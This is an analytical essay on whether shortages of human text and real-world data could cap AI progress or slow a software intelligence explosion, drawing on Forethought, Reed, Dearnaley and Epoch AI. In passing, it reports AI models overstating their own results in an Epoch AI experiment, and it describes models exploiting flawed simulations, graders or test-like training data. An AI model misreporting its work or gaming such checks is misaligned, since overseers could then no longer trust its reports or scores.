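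Mathematicians are also falling behind in explaining the results. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. Five days after the release, a shortened version appeared with 76,000 lines, about 1/220 as many as the original. Lean accepted both because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is short or illuminating. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

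### Where checking is slow or a matter of judgment

RLVR requires a very large number of checks. Yue and colleagues' experiment ran for 450 training steps, each with 128 problems and eight attempts per problem, which required about 460,000 checks. A computer can compare that many answers with a key in minutes. If each check were a week-long laboratory experiment, a thousand laboratories working in parallel would need almost nine years. If each check took an expert an hour, the work would take about 230 years of full-time labour.

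Better methods might need far fewer checks, and a fast but imperfect test can sometimes replace a slow one, as long as it predicts the real outcome. A model trained to do well in a simulated drug trial could learn to exploit errors in the simulation, and only a trial with patients would reveal this.

Skill in mathematics might also carry over to fields with slower feedback. One reader of Dearnaley's post suggested that a system with superhuman skill at formal proof could produce training data that helps a general model understand textbooks and papers better than it did before. That would help most in fields that depend on long chains of deduction, such as theoretical physics, and less where the hard part is finding out which assumptions are true. In the experiments on combining skills, models often failed to carry skills over even within mathematics, so there is little reason to expect automatic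 transfer to other fields.

In law, politics, history or literature, people would not always agree on an answer even with unlimited time. Developers can ask people to choose the better of two answers and train the model to produce what they prefer. The model may still surpass those people, because people can often recognise better work than they can produce. A reader can tell that one novel is better than another without being able to write either, and a judge may recognise a strong legal argument that no lawyer had thought of. This method reaches its limit when the people choosing can no longer tell a better answer from one that is only more persuasive.

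## Where could new data come from beyond the web?

A model that learns from checked attempts still needs problems to solve and results to check its answers against. The web supplies only some of these, so developers are looking elsewhere. The urgency of the search depends on how much usable human text remains.

### How much human text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the best-known estimate and revised it in 2024. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Multiplying these out gives roughly 440 trillion tokens, and allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the central estimate to 510 trillion. They also estimated other stocks, counting an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens:

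| Stock | Trillions of tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including pages that search engines don't reach | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images | 300 | not given |
| Video | 1,350 | not given |

Much of the text is too poor to train on. The research group Epoch AI judged that developers could use 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss, and that training on it repeatedly could increase its effective size up to fivefold. It puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI therefore expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

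In the original version, Epoch AI predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It moved the date because later research showed that carefully filtered web text can be better than collections of books and papers, and that models can learn from several passes over the same text.

Elon Musk said in January 2025 that the text had already run out (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*). *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) makes the narrower claim that developers have exhausted the high-quality public corpora. This is plausible and compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, because how much text counts as high-quality depends on how strict the filter is. FineWeb-Edu has only 1.3 trillion tokens, so a training run of 15 trillion tokens would have to go through it more than eleven times.

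With a looser filter, the limit is probably a few years away. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the effective stock of 300 trillion. At the old growth rate, a corpus would reach the size of the full stock in early 2029.

An estimate based on computing power gives a similar date. Epoch AI calculates that the stock of text is enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, if developers balance model size and data most efficiently. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about a fiftieth as much. According to Epoch AI, training runs have grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would take about two and a half years to grow fiftyfold. But developers often train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run, which would use up the stock sooner.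 Moving computing power into post-training would use it up later.

The limit comes much earlier in some languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). If its share of tokens is the same, the indexed web has about 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese, of which perhaps 0.7 to 2.7 trillion are good enough to use. A model can learn physics from English text, but it is less likely to learn Chinese local history that way. The Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

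### How far repetition stretches it

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared small models that saw the same text up to 16 times with models that saw only fresh text. On a second pass, a token was worth 87 to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about five passes with 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes with 300.

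At that average, five passes over the same text are as good as one pass over three times as much (1 + 4 × ½ = 3), and ten passes are as good as one pass over 5.5 times as much. The ten-pass figure is close to the most that Villalobos and colleagues allowed for, so repetition adds little to their estimate of the effective stock.

Repeating the same data eventually stops helping. With 500 million distinct tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves predict that a model with 164 million parameters does best after 5.3 passes through the data. Within the range they tested, using more computing power after that makes the model worse. This is a small intelligence ceiling for one training method, and a better method can raise it.

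Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for a way to learn more from the same data. They note that web text grows about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. They penalised large parameter values up to 30 times more heavily than usual and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. By their estimate, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well, even with unlimited computing power. They tested this mainly on 200 million tokens and expect the advantage to persist with more. A fivefold gain equals more than 50 years of growth in web text, but less than two years of growth in training sets at the old rate.

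Training time limits some of these methods. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026), updating a 1.5-billion-parameter model after smaller batches of text raised the number of useful passes from 8 to 20. Other changes raised it to 32. But smaller batches require more updates, which happen one after another. Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion distinct tokens could need over 20 years to get nearly all the benefit.

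Repetition also works better for some subjects than for others. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that replacing fresh text with repeats does more harm for code, medicine and Wikipedia. Repeating a corpus also cannot teach a model facts that the corpus does not contain.

### Scanned books

Printed books are a large source of text that crawlers cannot reach. Anthropic planned to have a contractor scan 500,000 to two million of them in six months, according to Lit Hub. Dataconomy (2025) reports that the company spent "many millions of dollars" buying used books, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages.

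If an average book has 100,000 words, two million books contain about 250 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of DeepSeek-V4's corpus, but about a quarter of the K2 Team's top quality tier. Books are valuable because professionals have edited them and older ones predate chatbots. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reports that the company ISBNdb advertised them to AI developers for that reason. ISBNdb later told Fortune (2026) that it had never launched the service.

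The law in the United States currently favours buying books over downloading pirated copies. The judge in a case against Anthropic considered training on books to be fair use, but not downloading them from piracy websites (Publishers Weekly, 2026). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. 404 Media later hid a tracking device in an order of about 1,000 books and followed it to an Amazon AI training facility (Willison, 2026). Other evidence that AI companies are buying books is weaker. Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026) describes a shop whose online orders rose from about three a day to dozens, but the sellers are only guessing who the buyers are.

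Scanning books can improve a corpus substantially, but only once. It would take about 256 million books to fill a corpus the size of DeepSeek-V4's with books alone.

### Experts and training environments

Developers can also pay people to write down what they know. According to Forethought, OpenAI's "Project Mercury" reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts AI companies' spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year. They still spend far more on computing. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If data became a tighter limit than computing, developers could afford to spend several times as much on data as they do now.

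Much of this work goes into training environments, which are artificial workplaces with tasks and automatic scoring. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes one company, Mechanize, where an engineer spends a week building each environment to correct one weakness noticed in a leading model. At that rate, a thousand engineers could make about 50,000 environments a year. If each week of work cost $8,000, the total would be $400 million, which a large developer could easily pay.

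Finding the right experts is harder. Peter McIntyre, who runs the environment maker Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that building environments that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions takes specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are few good ones to hire. He warned that companies that expand too quickly will "just produce slop".

### Data from use

Deployed AI systems process far more text than any archive holds. By mid-2025, Google's models were processing about 980 trillion tokens a month, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026). That is more than three times the effective stock of human text, but a lot of it is text that the models wrote or read repeatedly. The valuable part is what customers contribute, such as their documents, their corrections and whether they kept the code that a model wrote. Developers cannot use all of it. Forethought observes that AI companies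 win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

Some situations appear only when a system is in use. Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). That November, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

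Suppose a hazard comes up once in ten million miles. Waymo's cars would have encountered it about 27 times, while a test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would encounter it once every two years. Engineers can simulate a hazard thousands of times, but only after they know about it.

### Video, robots and laboratories

The web holds about 12.5 billion hours of video, assuming 30 tokens per second. Robot developers have used only a small fraction of it. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) mentions one company that trained on more than a million hours of human video. Another turned about 1,900 hours of first-person footage into more than 18,000 hours of robot training data. The conversion made the footage more usable but added no new observations of the world. A hundred people could record another 1,900 hours in less than three working days.

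Video shows what people do but not how hard they grip or push. Robots can measure the force they apply. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record 7.3 million hours a year, but someone would have to build them, then find them work and repair what they broke.

A fairly small set of scientific measurements can be very useful for training. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures by training on about 170,000 that laboratories had worked out over half a century. Automated laboratories, in which robots carry out the experiments, could collect some kinds of measurement much faster. If 100 of them each ran 200 experiments a day, they would take 23 days to run 460,000 experiments, the number of checks in Yue and colleagues' training run. At $10 per experiment, that would cost $4.6 million. This works only for short, cheap experiments, such as mixing chemicals, and not for studies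 that follow patients for years.

### Reed's case for waiting on deployment

Reed argues that AI confined to a data centre cannot become superhuman at most work, even if it takes over all AI research. Models are good at what they have practised and surprisingly bad at other things, so Reed sees no reason why skill at AI research should make them skilled at everything else.

For most jobs, AI models have nothing to practise on. Programmers have put billions of lines of their actual work online, but for running a company or negotiating a treaty, the web mostly has descriptions and advice. Reed estimates that without the internet, today's methods would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to get models as far as they have come in coding. Most other jobs are still in the position coding would be in without the internet. Reed thinks a more efficient learner would not help, because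 it cannot learn from data that do not exist.

Simulation does not solve this, for two reasons. First, AI researchers in a data centre cannot tell whether a simulated skill is real. Reed points to a well-known programming test on which human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic graders accept. The second reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. What customers want becomes known only when they choose, so the information does not exist until a product is on sale. Reed concludes that superhuman skill outside coding has to wait until companies use AI throughout the economy, because otherwise AI would only get better at its own tests.

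Reed's examples from board games are less convincing. Claude writes well about the card game Dominion but plays it poorly, which does show that writing well about a game does not guarantee playing it well. But Dominion has fixed rules, so a computer could learn it by playing millions of games against itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. Reed's point about preferences is stronger, but human entrepreneurs do not know what customers will want either, and an AI could do better than they do with the same sales figures. Unexpressed preferences therefore limit how fast anyone can learn them, but they do not keep AI at or below the human level.

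### Forethought's reply

Forethought accepts that today's methods would need far too much data, but it expects AI researchers to invent a learning method at least as efficient as a person's before AI moves into most jobs. Learning methods often transfer well between tasks, even though trained networks transfer poorly. AlphaZero used the same learning method to master both chess and Go, and human brains evolved for hunting but can learn string theory.

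Such a learner would need only about as much experience as a person does. Forethought suggests that for each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which adds up to 333 years of experience. Paying them $50 an hour for 40 hours a week would cost about $34 million per job, or $34 billion for a thousand jobs. For comparison, Anthropic is spending close to $40 billion a year on computing.

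Recording partly answers Reed's argument, because it creates the missing records without putting AI to work first. The remaining disagreement is mostly about efficiency. The low end of Reed's estimate for coding is twenty billion hours, or about ten million working years, which is 30,000 times Forethought's 333.

People are evidence that efficiency on that scale is possible. A college-aged person has encountered about 350 million words, according to *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), while DeepSeek-V4's corpus has about 70,000 times as many. The comparison is rough, because people also learn by seeing and acting in the world, and no person knows as much as a large model. Developers are still far from closing the gap, since they would need seven successive improvements as large as the one Kim and colleagues found to improve efficiency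 more than 30,000-fold. Forethought's reply therefore depends on AI speeding up AI research first.

The 333 years also have a weakness that better learning would not fix. A thousand people working side by side for four months see many situations but few long-term consequences. It may take an architect several winters to learn whether a roof leaks, and a manager may wait years to find out whether a hire was a mistake. The recordings would also contain few rare events. Something that happens once in a 40-year career would appear about eight times, but something that happens once in 1,000 working years would have only a 28% chance of appearing. Old company and medical records could fill some of these gaps.

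### Would companies share their data?

A company that lets an AI developer learn from its best staff may help its competitors, who could use the resulting AI. Forethought answers that the developer could pay the company more than the know-how is worth to it. Suppose the know-how would earn the company $50 million, while an AI trained on it would create $500 million of value across the economy. Any price in between could leave both sides better off, as long as the developer can keep enough of the $500 million. If several developers sell similar AI systems, competition may pass most of that value on to customers, and the developer would offer less.

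Forethought's second answer is an exclusive deal in which the trained AI works only for the company that supplied the data. This protects the secret but slows learning. A company with 20 people in a role would collect less than seven years of experience in four months, instead of 333 years. That might be plenty for an AI that learns as efficiently as a person, but not for today's models.

Companies are most likely to share what they know when many of them know much the same thing, because an AI developer needs only a few to agree and the others would then have to keep up. A company with knowledge that nobody else has, such as the chipmaker TSMC, is less likely to share it. Reed told Transformer that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera, the first attempt to use the recordings would fail, and that such frictions could lengthen the process by several years. Forethought guesses that AI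 would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion, but concedes that distrust, employees and the law could get in the way.

### Slower progress or a lower ceiling

A shortage of real-world data can delay progress without limiting how far it goes. Suppose each round of experiments takes five years and makes a technology 20% better. After ten rounds, or 50 years, the technology is about six times as good. Quicker experiments would bring the same result sooner.

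If the gain instead halved each time, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, the technology would level off at about 46% above its starting point, however quickly the experiments ran. Only this second pattern is an intelligence ceiling. It would arise if the remaining measurements provided less and less new information, or if each further gain required so much more data that progress kept slowing.

Reed describes a delay and says outright that superintelligence is possible. Transformer likewise finds that the two sides disagree mainly about timing. One expects AI to start transforming the world within months of taking over its own research, while the other thinks it could take five years, 20 years or longer. Both accept that some experiments will stay slow. An AI might have to wait 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing. It could test a thousand medicines at once and look for early signs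 in the blood, but only the full trial would show whether those signs had predicted longer lives.

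## Would data limits stop AI research from speeding itself up?

Forethought's reply to Reed depends on AI first becoming far better at AI research inside a data centre. In a software intelligence explosion, the pace of research has to keep rising while the amount of computing hardware stays roughly fixed, so a single jump to a faster pace is not enough.

### When one improvement speeds up the next

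Forethought explains the condition with a toy model. A data centre has room for one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing power a researcher needs, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. The easiest ideas are now gone, so the next halving takes more papers. If it takes six, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

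Suppose instead that the number of papers needed rises by only half at each step, from 2 to 3 to 4.5. The steps then take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many of them would take 8 months in total. Real progress would hit physical limits long before that, but it would accelerate until then. Steps get shorter only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time, because the workforce doubles each time.

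Forethought sums this up in a single number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles in capability when the total research done so far doubles. Doubling the software takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the previous doubling did, and twice as many AI researchers do the work. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before it. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

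| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | Progress slows |
| 1.0 | 100% | Progress is exponential |
| 1.4 | 82% | Progress accelerates |
| 3.0 | 63% | Progress accelerates quickly |

Researchers can estimate *r* today by comparing the growth of human research effort with the improvement in software. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, so the data do not rule out a slowdown. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures measure research effort crudely, by the number of researchers. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise.

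Software could still improve quickly with *r* below 1. If *r* were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software would become about 32 times as capable in ten months. During the first few months, it could be hard to tell this slowing growth from an explosion.

### Forethought's case

In its September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought asks whether a data shortage could push progress below that line. It considers the quantity, quality and coverage of data separately.

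Forethought is least worried about the quantity of data. Software progress, as Forethought defines it, does not require more data, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment. If hardware stayed fixed, a developer could not train on exponentially growing amounts of text anyway.

High-quality data is harder to get. Expert demonstrations and training environments built from existing software both capture skills that people already have. Forethought calls the best data of this kind the "human-quality ceiling". To get above that level, AI has to produce better examples than any it has seen. For instance, it could think about a problem for a very long time and then train its successor to reach the answer directly, but this takes scarce computing power.

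Forethought nevertheless expects it to work, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer are easier than solving it. The computer-checked proofs of autumn 2026 are good evidence for this in mathematics. Forethought adds that in many areas the data are already close to the human ceiling. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

The coverage problem arises when AI invents something new. Models have learned a great deal about the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, from the millions of posts, tutorials and programs people have written about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such literature will exist. The AI can write up the new technique, but a model that needs a huge number of varied examples will not master it from a handful of papers. An AI that matched human researchers on Transformers could therefore fall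 behind them on its own invention. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax".

A developer can make up for the shortage of data about a new technique by having AI write a large and varied corpus about it, or by finding learning methods that need fewer examples. In the long run, AI might have the advantage over human researchers. Forethought points out that no person can have ten years' experience of a brand-new technique, while thousands of copies of an AI could practise it at once.

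A reader of the essay raised a more serious problem. Researchers need judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, and that judgement goes out of date as the field moves. If AI needs far more examples than people do to update its judgement, AI research may be unable to speed itself up until AI learns as efficiently as people. Forethought's partial answer is that constant testing and enormous amounts of thinking could make up for poor judgement, though this would take a lot of resources.

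Forethought concludes that data bottlenecks would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it takes. It is less confident about the period before AI can do the research. The web is full of code but has much less that shows how a good researcher decides what to try next, so developers may have to build training data for the job one part at a time. Reed likewise told Transformer that an AI needs data to master AI research in the first place. A shortage could therefore delay the start of an explosion by years, even if it could not stop one that had begun.

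### Does the handicap stay the same?

Forethought's conclusion depends on the claim that a data bottleneck would slow every stage of progress beyond human level by the same proportion, because none of those stages can draw on human examples. Suppose that without a bottleneck, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. Forethought suggests that with a bottleneck, the same stages might take six months and six weeks. Both would take 50% longer, but the second would still be much shorter than the first.

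A longer series of steps shows how much depends on this. Suppose step *k* takes 12 × 0.7ᵏ months, counting from zero, so that each step is 30% shorter than the last. A data shortage then multiplies the length of each step, either by 1.5 every time or by a factor that starts at 1 and grows 1.5-fold with every step:

| Step | No handicap | Constant handicap of 1.5 | Handicap that grows 1.5-fold per step |
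|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 18.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Second | 8.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Third | 5.9 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| Fourth | 4.1 | 6.2 | 13.9 |
| Fifth | 2.9 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| All steps together | 40 | 60 | No limit |

The constant handicap adds 20 months but changes nothing else. With the growing handicap, each step takes 5% longer than the one before (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05), so the acceleration ends.

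Forethought claims more than it needs to here. Progress can still accelerate while a handicap grows, as long as the handicap grows by a factor of less than 1/0.7, or about 1.43, per step. If it grows by a factor of 1.2, all the steps together take 75 months. If it instead rises by a fixed amount, from 1 to 1.5 to 2 and so on, the second step is slightly longer than the first, but later ones get shorter and the total is about 87 months. The handicap has less room to grow if the acceleration is weaker to begin with. With an *r* of 1.4, a handicap that grew by 22% with each doubling of software would cancel the acceleration.

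The paradigm tax probably grows at first and eventually stops growing. AI's first invention would make part of the human literature obsolete, and its tenth might make nearly all of it obsolete. After that, further inventions could add little to the loss. This fits the temporary slowdown that Forethought describes.

High-quality data, however, may get harder to make with each step above the human level, because the answers may be harder to check as they get further from anything people understand. Forethought is right that neither of two successive steps above that level can use human examples, but making good data could still be harder at the second. The usual estimates of *r* include a rise in difficulty, but they come from years when developers could still improve their data by extracting more human skill. They don't show how fast the difficulty rises once developers can no longer do that.

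Data limits could also have the opposite effect. Forethought mentions the possibility that data quality gets steadily harder to improve as it approaches the human level. That difficulty would already be slowing progress today and would stop increasing once AI passed that level, so *r* would rise. Forethought thinks this is less likely, because copying existing skill and creating new skill seem to be different kinds of work.

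### The cost of writing a smarter internet

Dearnaley's *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* gives a reason to expect a handicap that keeps growing. Once human text no longer helps, AI agents have to write the text from which their successors learn. Dearnaley assumes that agents *k* times as smart need a model *k* times as large. Under the standard scaling rule for language models, a model *k* times as large needs *k* times as much training text. Each word of it also costs *k* times as much to produce, because a larger model has to write it. The total cost therefore rises by

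*k* × *k* = *k*².

Agents 2.4 times as smart as people would need a body of text that takes about 5.8 times as much computing power to produce as simulating the writing of the human internet. If computing power grows only *k*-fold between generations, writing each new body of text takes *k* times as long as the last. The growing handicap in the table above is this slowdown with a *k* of 1.5. Any physical experiments the smarter agents wrote about would require additional resources.

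The first such internet might be affordable. At the per-token cost of Niklaus and colleagues' rewritten web pages, text equal to Epoch AI's effective stock of 300 trillion tokens would cost about $27 million. Original work by a strong model that thinks for a long time would cost much more. At 1,000 times the price per token, the total would be $27 billion, about two thirds of what Anthropic spends on computing in a year. With a *k* of 1.5 and no gain in efficiency, the next two generations would then cost about $61 billion and $137 billion.

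But a software intelligence explosion consists of efficiency gains. If each generation can do the same work with a quarter of the computing power, writing that would otherwise take 2.25 times as long takes only 56% as long as before. If efficiency only doubles, the writing takes 12.5% longer each time.

Dearnaley acknowledges that early on, each gain in intelligence would probably raise computing power by much more than *k*-fold, so the need for extra text would hardly matter. The slowdown appears only when hardware approaches its physical limits and the easy software gains are gone, and Dearnaley admits choosing the growth rate of computing power that makes the argument work. The argument therefore supports the claim that an explosion would eventually end better than the claim that one could not start.

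The argument also assumes that AI will keep needing so much text. Dearnaley argues that a language model's training procedure does not improve as the model gets smarter, because it still adjusts the parameters in small steps. People learn from far less text, but evolution gave them brains with much specialised structure. This assumption fails if AI researchers find a much more efficient training procedure, as Forethought expects.

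### Computing power as a rival explanation

If AI research did slow down, data limits would not be the only possible cause. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power, so a million AI researchers with the same computers as before might spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If research depends equally on labour *L* and computing power *C*, a standard formula for its output is

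*Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Suppose labour grows a hundredfold and computing power stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, output rises about thirtyfold, because researchers can design better experiments and run fewer of them. With an elasticity of 0.5, output nearly doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that an explosion requires both an elasticity above 1 and improvements that outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas. It estimates an elasticity above 1 in a baseline model but below 1 in a model built around experiments at the scale of the most advanced systems. The answer therefore depends on the choice of model, and the existing data cannot determine which model is right.

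Forethought examined the same objection in a rough research note, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and did not find it convincing. In its later essay on data, Forethought is more worried about one version of the objection. Some new methods pay off only in larger training runs, so progress might be half as fast if the runs stopped growing. That would halve *r*. If *r* fell from 1.4 to 0.7, for example, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last instead of 18% less time. Forethought says this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion", but counts it as a limit on computing power rather than data.

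Training time could set another limit. In the example with 12-month steps, the fifth step takes less than three months. If training a new model always took three months, the steps would stop getting shorter at that point, and progress would be rapid but steady instead of accelerating. Forethought expects developers to avoid this by using some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs.

Developers increasingly use computing power to make data, so the two are hard to separate. Transformer reports that AI companies spend most of their research computing on producing data and on internal experiments, and only a minority on final training runs. Some guesses put data generation alone at about 20% of the total. The share would presumably be higher above the human level, where AI has to think at length to produce each good example. A company that ran short of data could then mainly need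 more computers.

Building training environments for AI also takes human labour. A reader commenting on an Epoch AI essay expected developers to have spent tens of billions of dollars on these environments by the time AI can do AI research. If progress had required that much effort up to then, the reader saw little reason to think that software alone could continue it. Forethought would counter that AI could then build the environments itself.

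### What happens when AI does AI research

AI already does much of the work at the companies that develop it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from chatbots that supplied snippets of code to agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, which summarises Anthropic's figures, Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent, Claude Code. By 2026 each person was producing eight times as much code.

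Writing code faster speeds up only part of AI research. Suppose half the time on a project goes to programming and the other half to choosing ideas and waiting for experiments. If programming becomes eight times as fast and nothing else changes, the project becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if programming took no time at all, the project would be only twice as fast.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI is automating some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. It also reports that the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and that Gemini 4 Argon scored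 above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

Less than two months later, the head of Google DeepMind sounded more impressed. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI can do this without making each round of improvement faster than the last, so the two statements are compatible. The October report deserves more weight because it measured the pace of progress, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general impression in an interview. Something may also have changed in between, but a faster release schedule is weak evidence of that, because a company can release models more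 often by making each step smaller.

A more direct test is whether AI can invent a new training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI let two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to match the performance of a recent human-invented method they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which had already been exposed to the method, did better but didn't fully solve the task.

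The result suggests that writing code is no longer the hardest part of AI research. It also fits Forethought's paradigm tax, since information that a new technique existed did not enable a model to use it as well as its inventors did. But one task cannot show whether the models lacked examples of the technique, good judgement or enough attempts. Companies have since released stronger models, and in October internal models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which shows how quickly an apparent lack of originality can disappear in a field where answers can be checked exactly.

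Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that AI research will remain much less tidy than mathematics. Researchers examine data, build intuitions and sometimes commit to a large training run on a hunch. When the team behind the open model Tülu 3 added a small set of synthetic instructions, the model unexpectedly got better at mathematics and reasoning. Interconnects considers this a lucky find that an AI optimising a narrow score would probably have missed. A reader replied that an AI able to do all of AI research would, by definition, match people at the parts that rely on intuition too. That is true, but it doesn't settle how long such an AI would take to build, which is where the lack of data on research judgement matters most.

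### How much measured progress is better data?

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that were the most capable of their time.

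This supports the idea that software can improve a lot even if training runs stop getting larger. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the improvements may still depend on a growing number of experiments.

"Algorithmic progress" in such estimates usually means any gain that computing power does not explain, so it includes gains from better data. Forethought considers it quite plausible that data account for a large fraction of this progress. When Kang and colleagues mixed rewritten pages into unfiltered web text, the change sped up training by about as much as a year of measured algorithmic progress, although ordinary filtering might have achieved part of the gain.

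Some of the measured progress may be even narrower. According to Interconnects, AI companies commonly buy training data that look almost identical to popular tests. Training on these data raises scores for the same amount of computing power, which looks like a better algorithm even if the model has improved at little besides the test.

The share matters because estimates of *r* count gains from data as progress in software. If data provide a share *s* of that progress, and a fraction *d* of their contribution disappears above the human level, the true value is

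*r* × (1 − *sd*).

If *r* is 1.4 and data provide half of the progress, losing their whole contribution lowers *r* to 0.7, and progress slows. Losing half of their contribution lowers *r* to 1.05, and each doubling takes only 3% less time than the last. Losing the whole contribution would end the acceleration even if data provided only 29% of the progress.

Forethought's constant handicap avoids this result because it assumes that better data remain available and that the extra resources needed to get them stay stable. That assumption is more plausible for some parts of AI research than for others. A developer can measure whether a program runs faster or a model predicts text better, so AI can generate its own examples of good engineering and check them with few resources. But AI may have to carry out a research programme to learn whether it will produce useful results in two years, and doing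 so takes time and computing power that could have gone into the next model.

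## What observations would tell a ceiling from an explosion?

Scores can keep rising until they reach a ceiling, and an explosion can include a few flat months, so the most useful observations are those that would differ depending on which explanation is correct. There are four possible explanations to distinguish: AI text on the web imposes a ceiling; progress slows for another reason, such as a shortage of computing power or money, or harder remaining problems; progress continues at a steady rate; or progress accelerates.

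| Sign | Ceiling caused by AI text | Slowdown from another cause | Steady progress | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same training on old and new crawls | New crawls give worse models, by a margin that grows each year | No growing gap | No growing gap | No growing gap |
| Removing AI text from a new crawl | Repairs much of the damage | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Rare facts and variety of output | Decline before average scores do | Improve more slowly | Keep improving | Improve faster |
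| Prediction error on new human text | Levels off | Falls more slowly | Falls steadily | Falls faster and faster |
| More computing power | Helps less and less | Restores progress if computing was the limit | Helps as before | Progress speeds up even without it |
| Differences between fields | Fields without quick checks stall first | Most fields slow together | No particular pattern | Fields with quick checks speed up first |

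Running out of human text would also make prediction error level off, so only the observations in the first two rows can identify AI text as the cause. A single jump to a faster pace counts here as steady progress, not acceleration.

The explanations can also be true in different places. Models could accelerate in mathematics while AI text held back their knowledge of local history.

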